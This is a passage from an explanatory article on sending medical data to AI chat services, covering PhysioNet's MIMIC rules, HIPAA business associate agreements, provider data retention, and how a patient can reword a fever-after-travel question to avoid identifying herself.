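PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (April 2023) suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service to researchers who wanted to use GPT models, as long as they opted out of human review. Its *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) is stricter and strongly recommends local models. Researchers who use a cloud service must make sure that it stores nothing, and should check that it doesn't train on the data or let people read it. PhysioNet warns that even a service advertised as zero retention may keep data in internal logs or caches, and it doesn't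 endorse any provider.

Under those rules, a researcher can't send MIMIC notes to Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's standard terms, because Anthropic keeps a copy for 30 days and PhysioNet's agreement doesn't allow a supplier to keep copies, even under contract. A hospital with a BAA may send notes to the same model with the patients' names still in them, because HIPAA allows a supplier to keep copies under contract.

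### A patient with no contract

Lindqvist can't sign a BAA for her own ChatGPT account. Zero retention has never applied to OpenAI's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Two users allege in a proposed class action that staff at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without the users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, but no court has ruled on that claim.

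She can turn off training on her chats and delete conversations when she has finished with them. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. She can also ask whether her clinic has a tool covered by a BAA and would enter her question into it for her.

The simplest protection is to write a fresh question instead of pasting in the note. She knows which details point to her, and she can keep the ones that matter medically:

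> A 47-year-old woman with Graves' disease came back from the Brazilian Amazon and developed a fever seven days later. Her work brings her into contact with ships' crews from abroad. What could it be, and how urgent is it?

This question contains no name, date, record number or hospital, and it keeps the details that suggest malaria. It should also mention any thyroid drugs she takes. OpenAI can still connect the question to her account. If that worries her, she can ask a small model on her own laptop, but its medical advice may be less reliable. She has a fever after a trip to the Amazon, so she shouldn't let either model delay a blood test.
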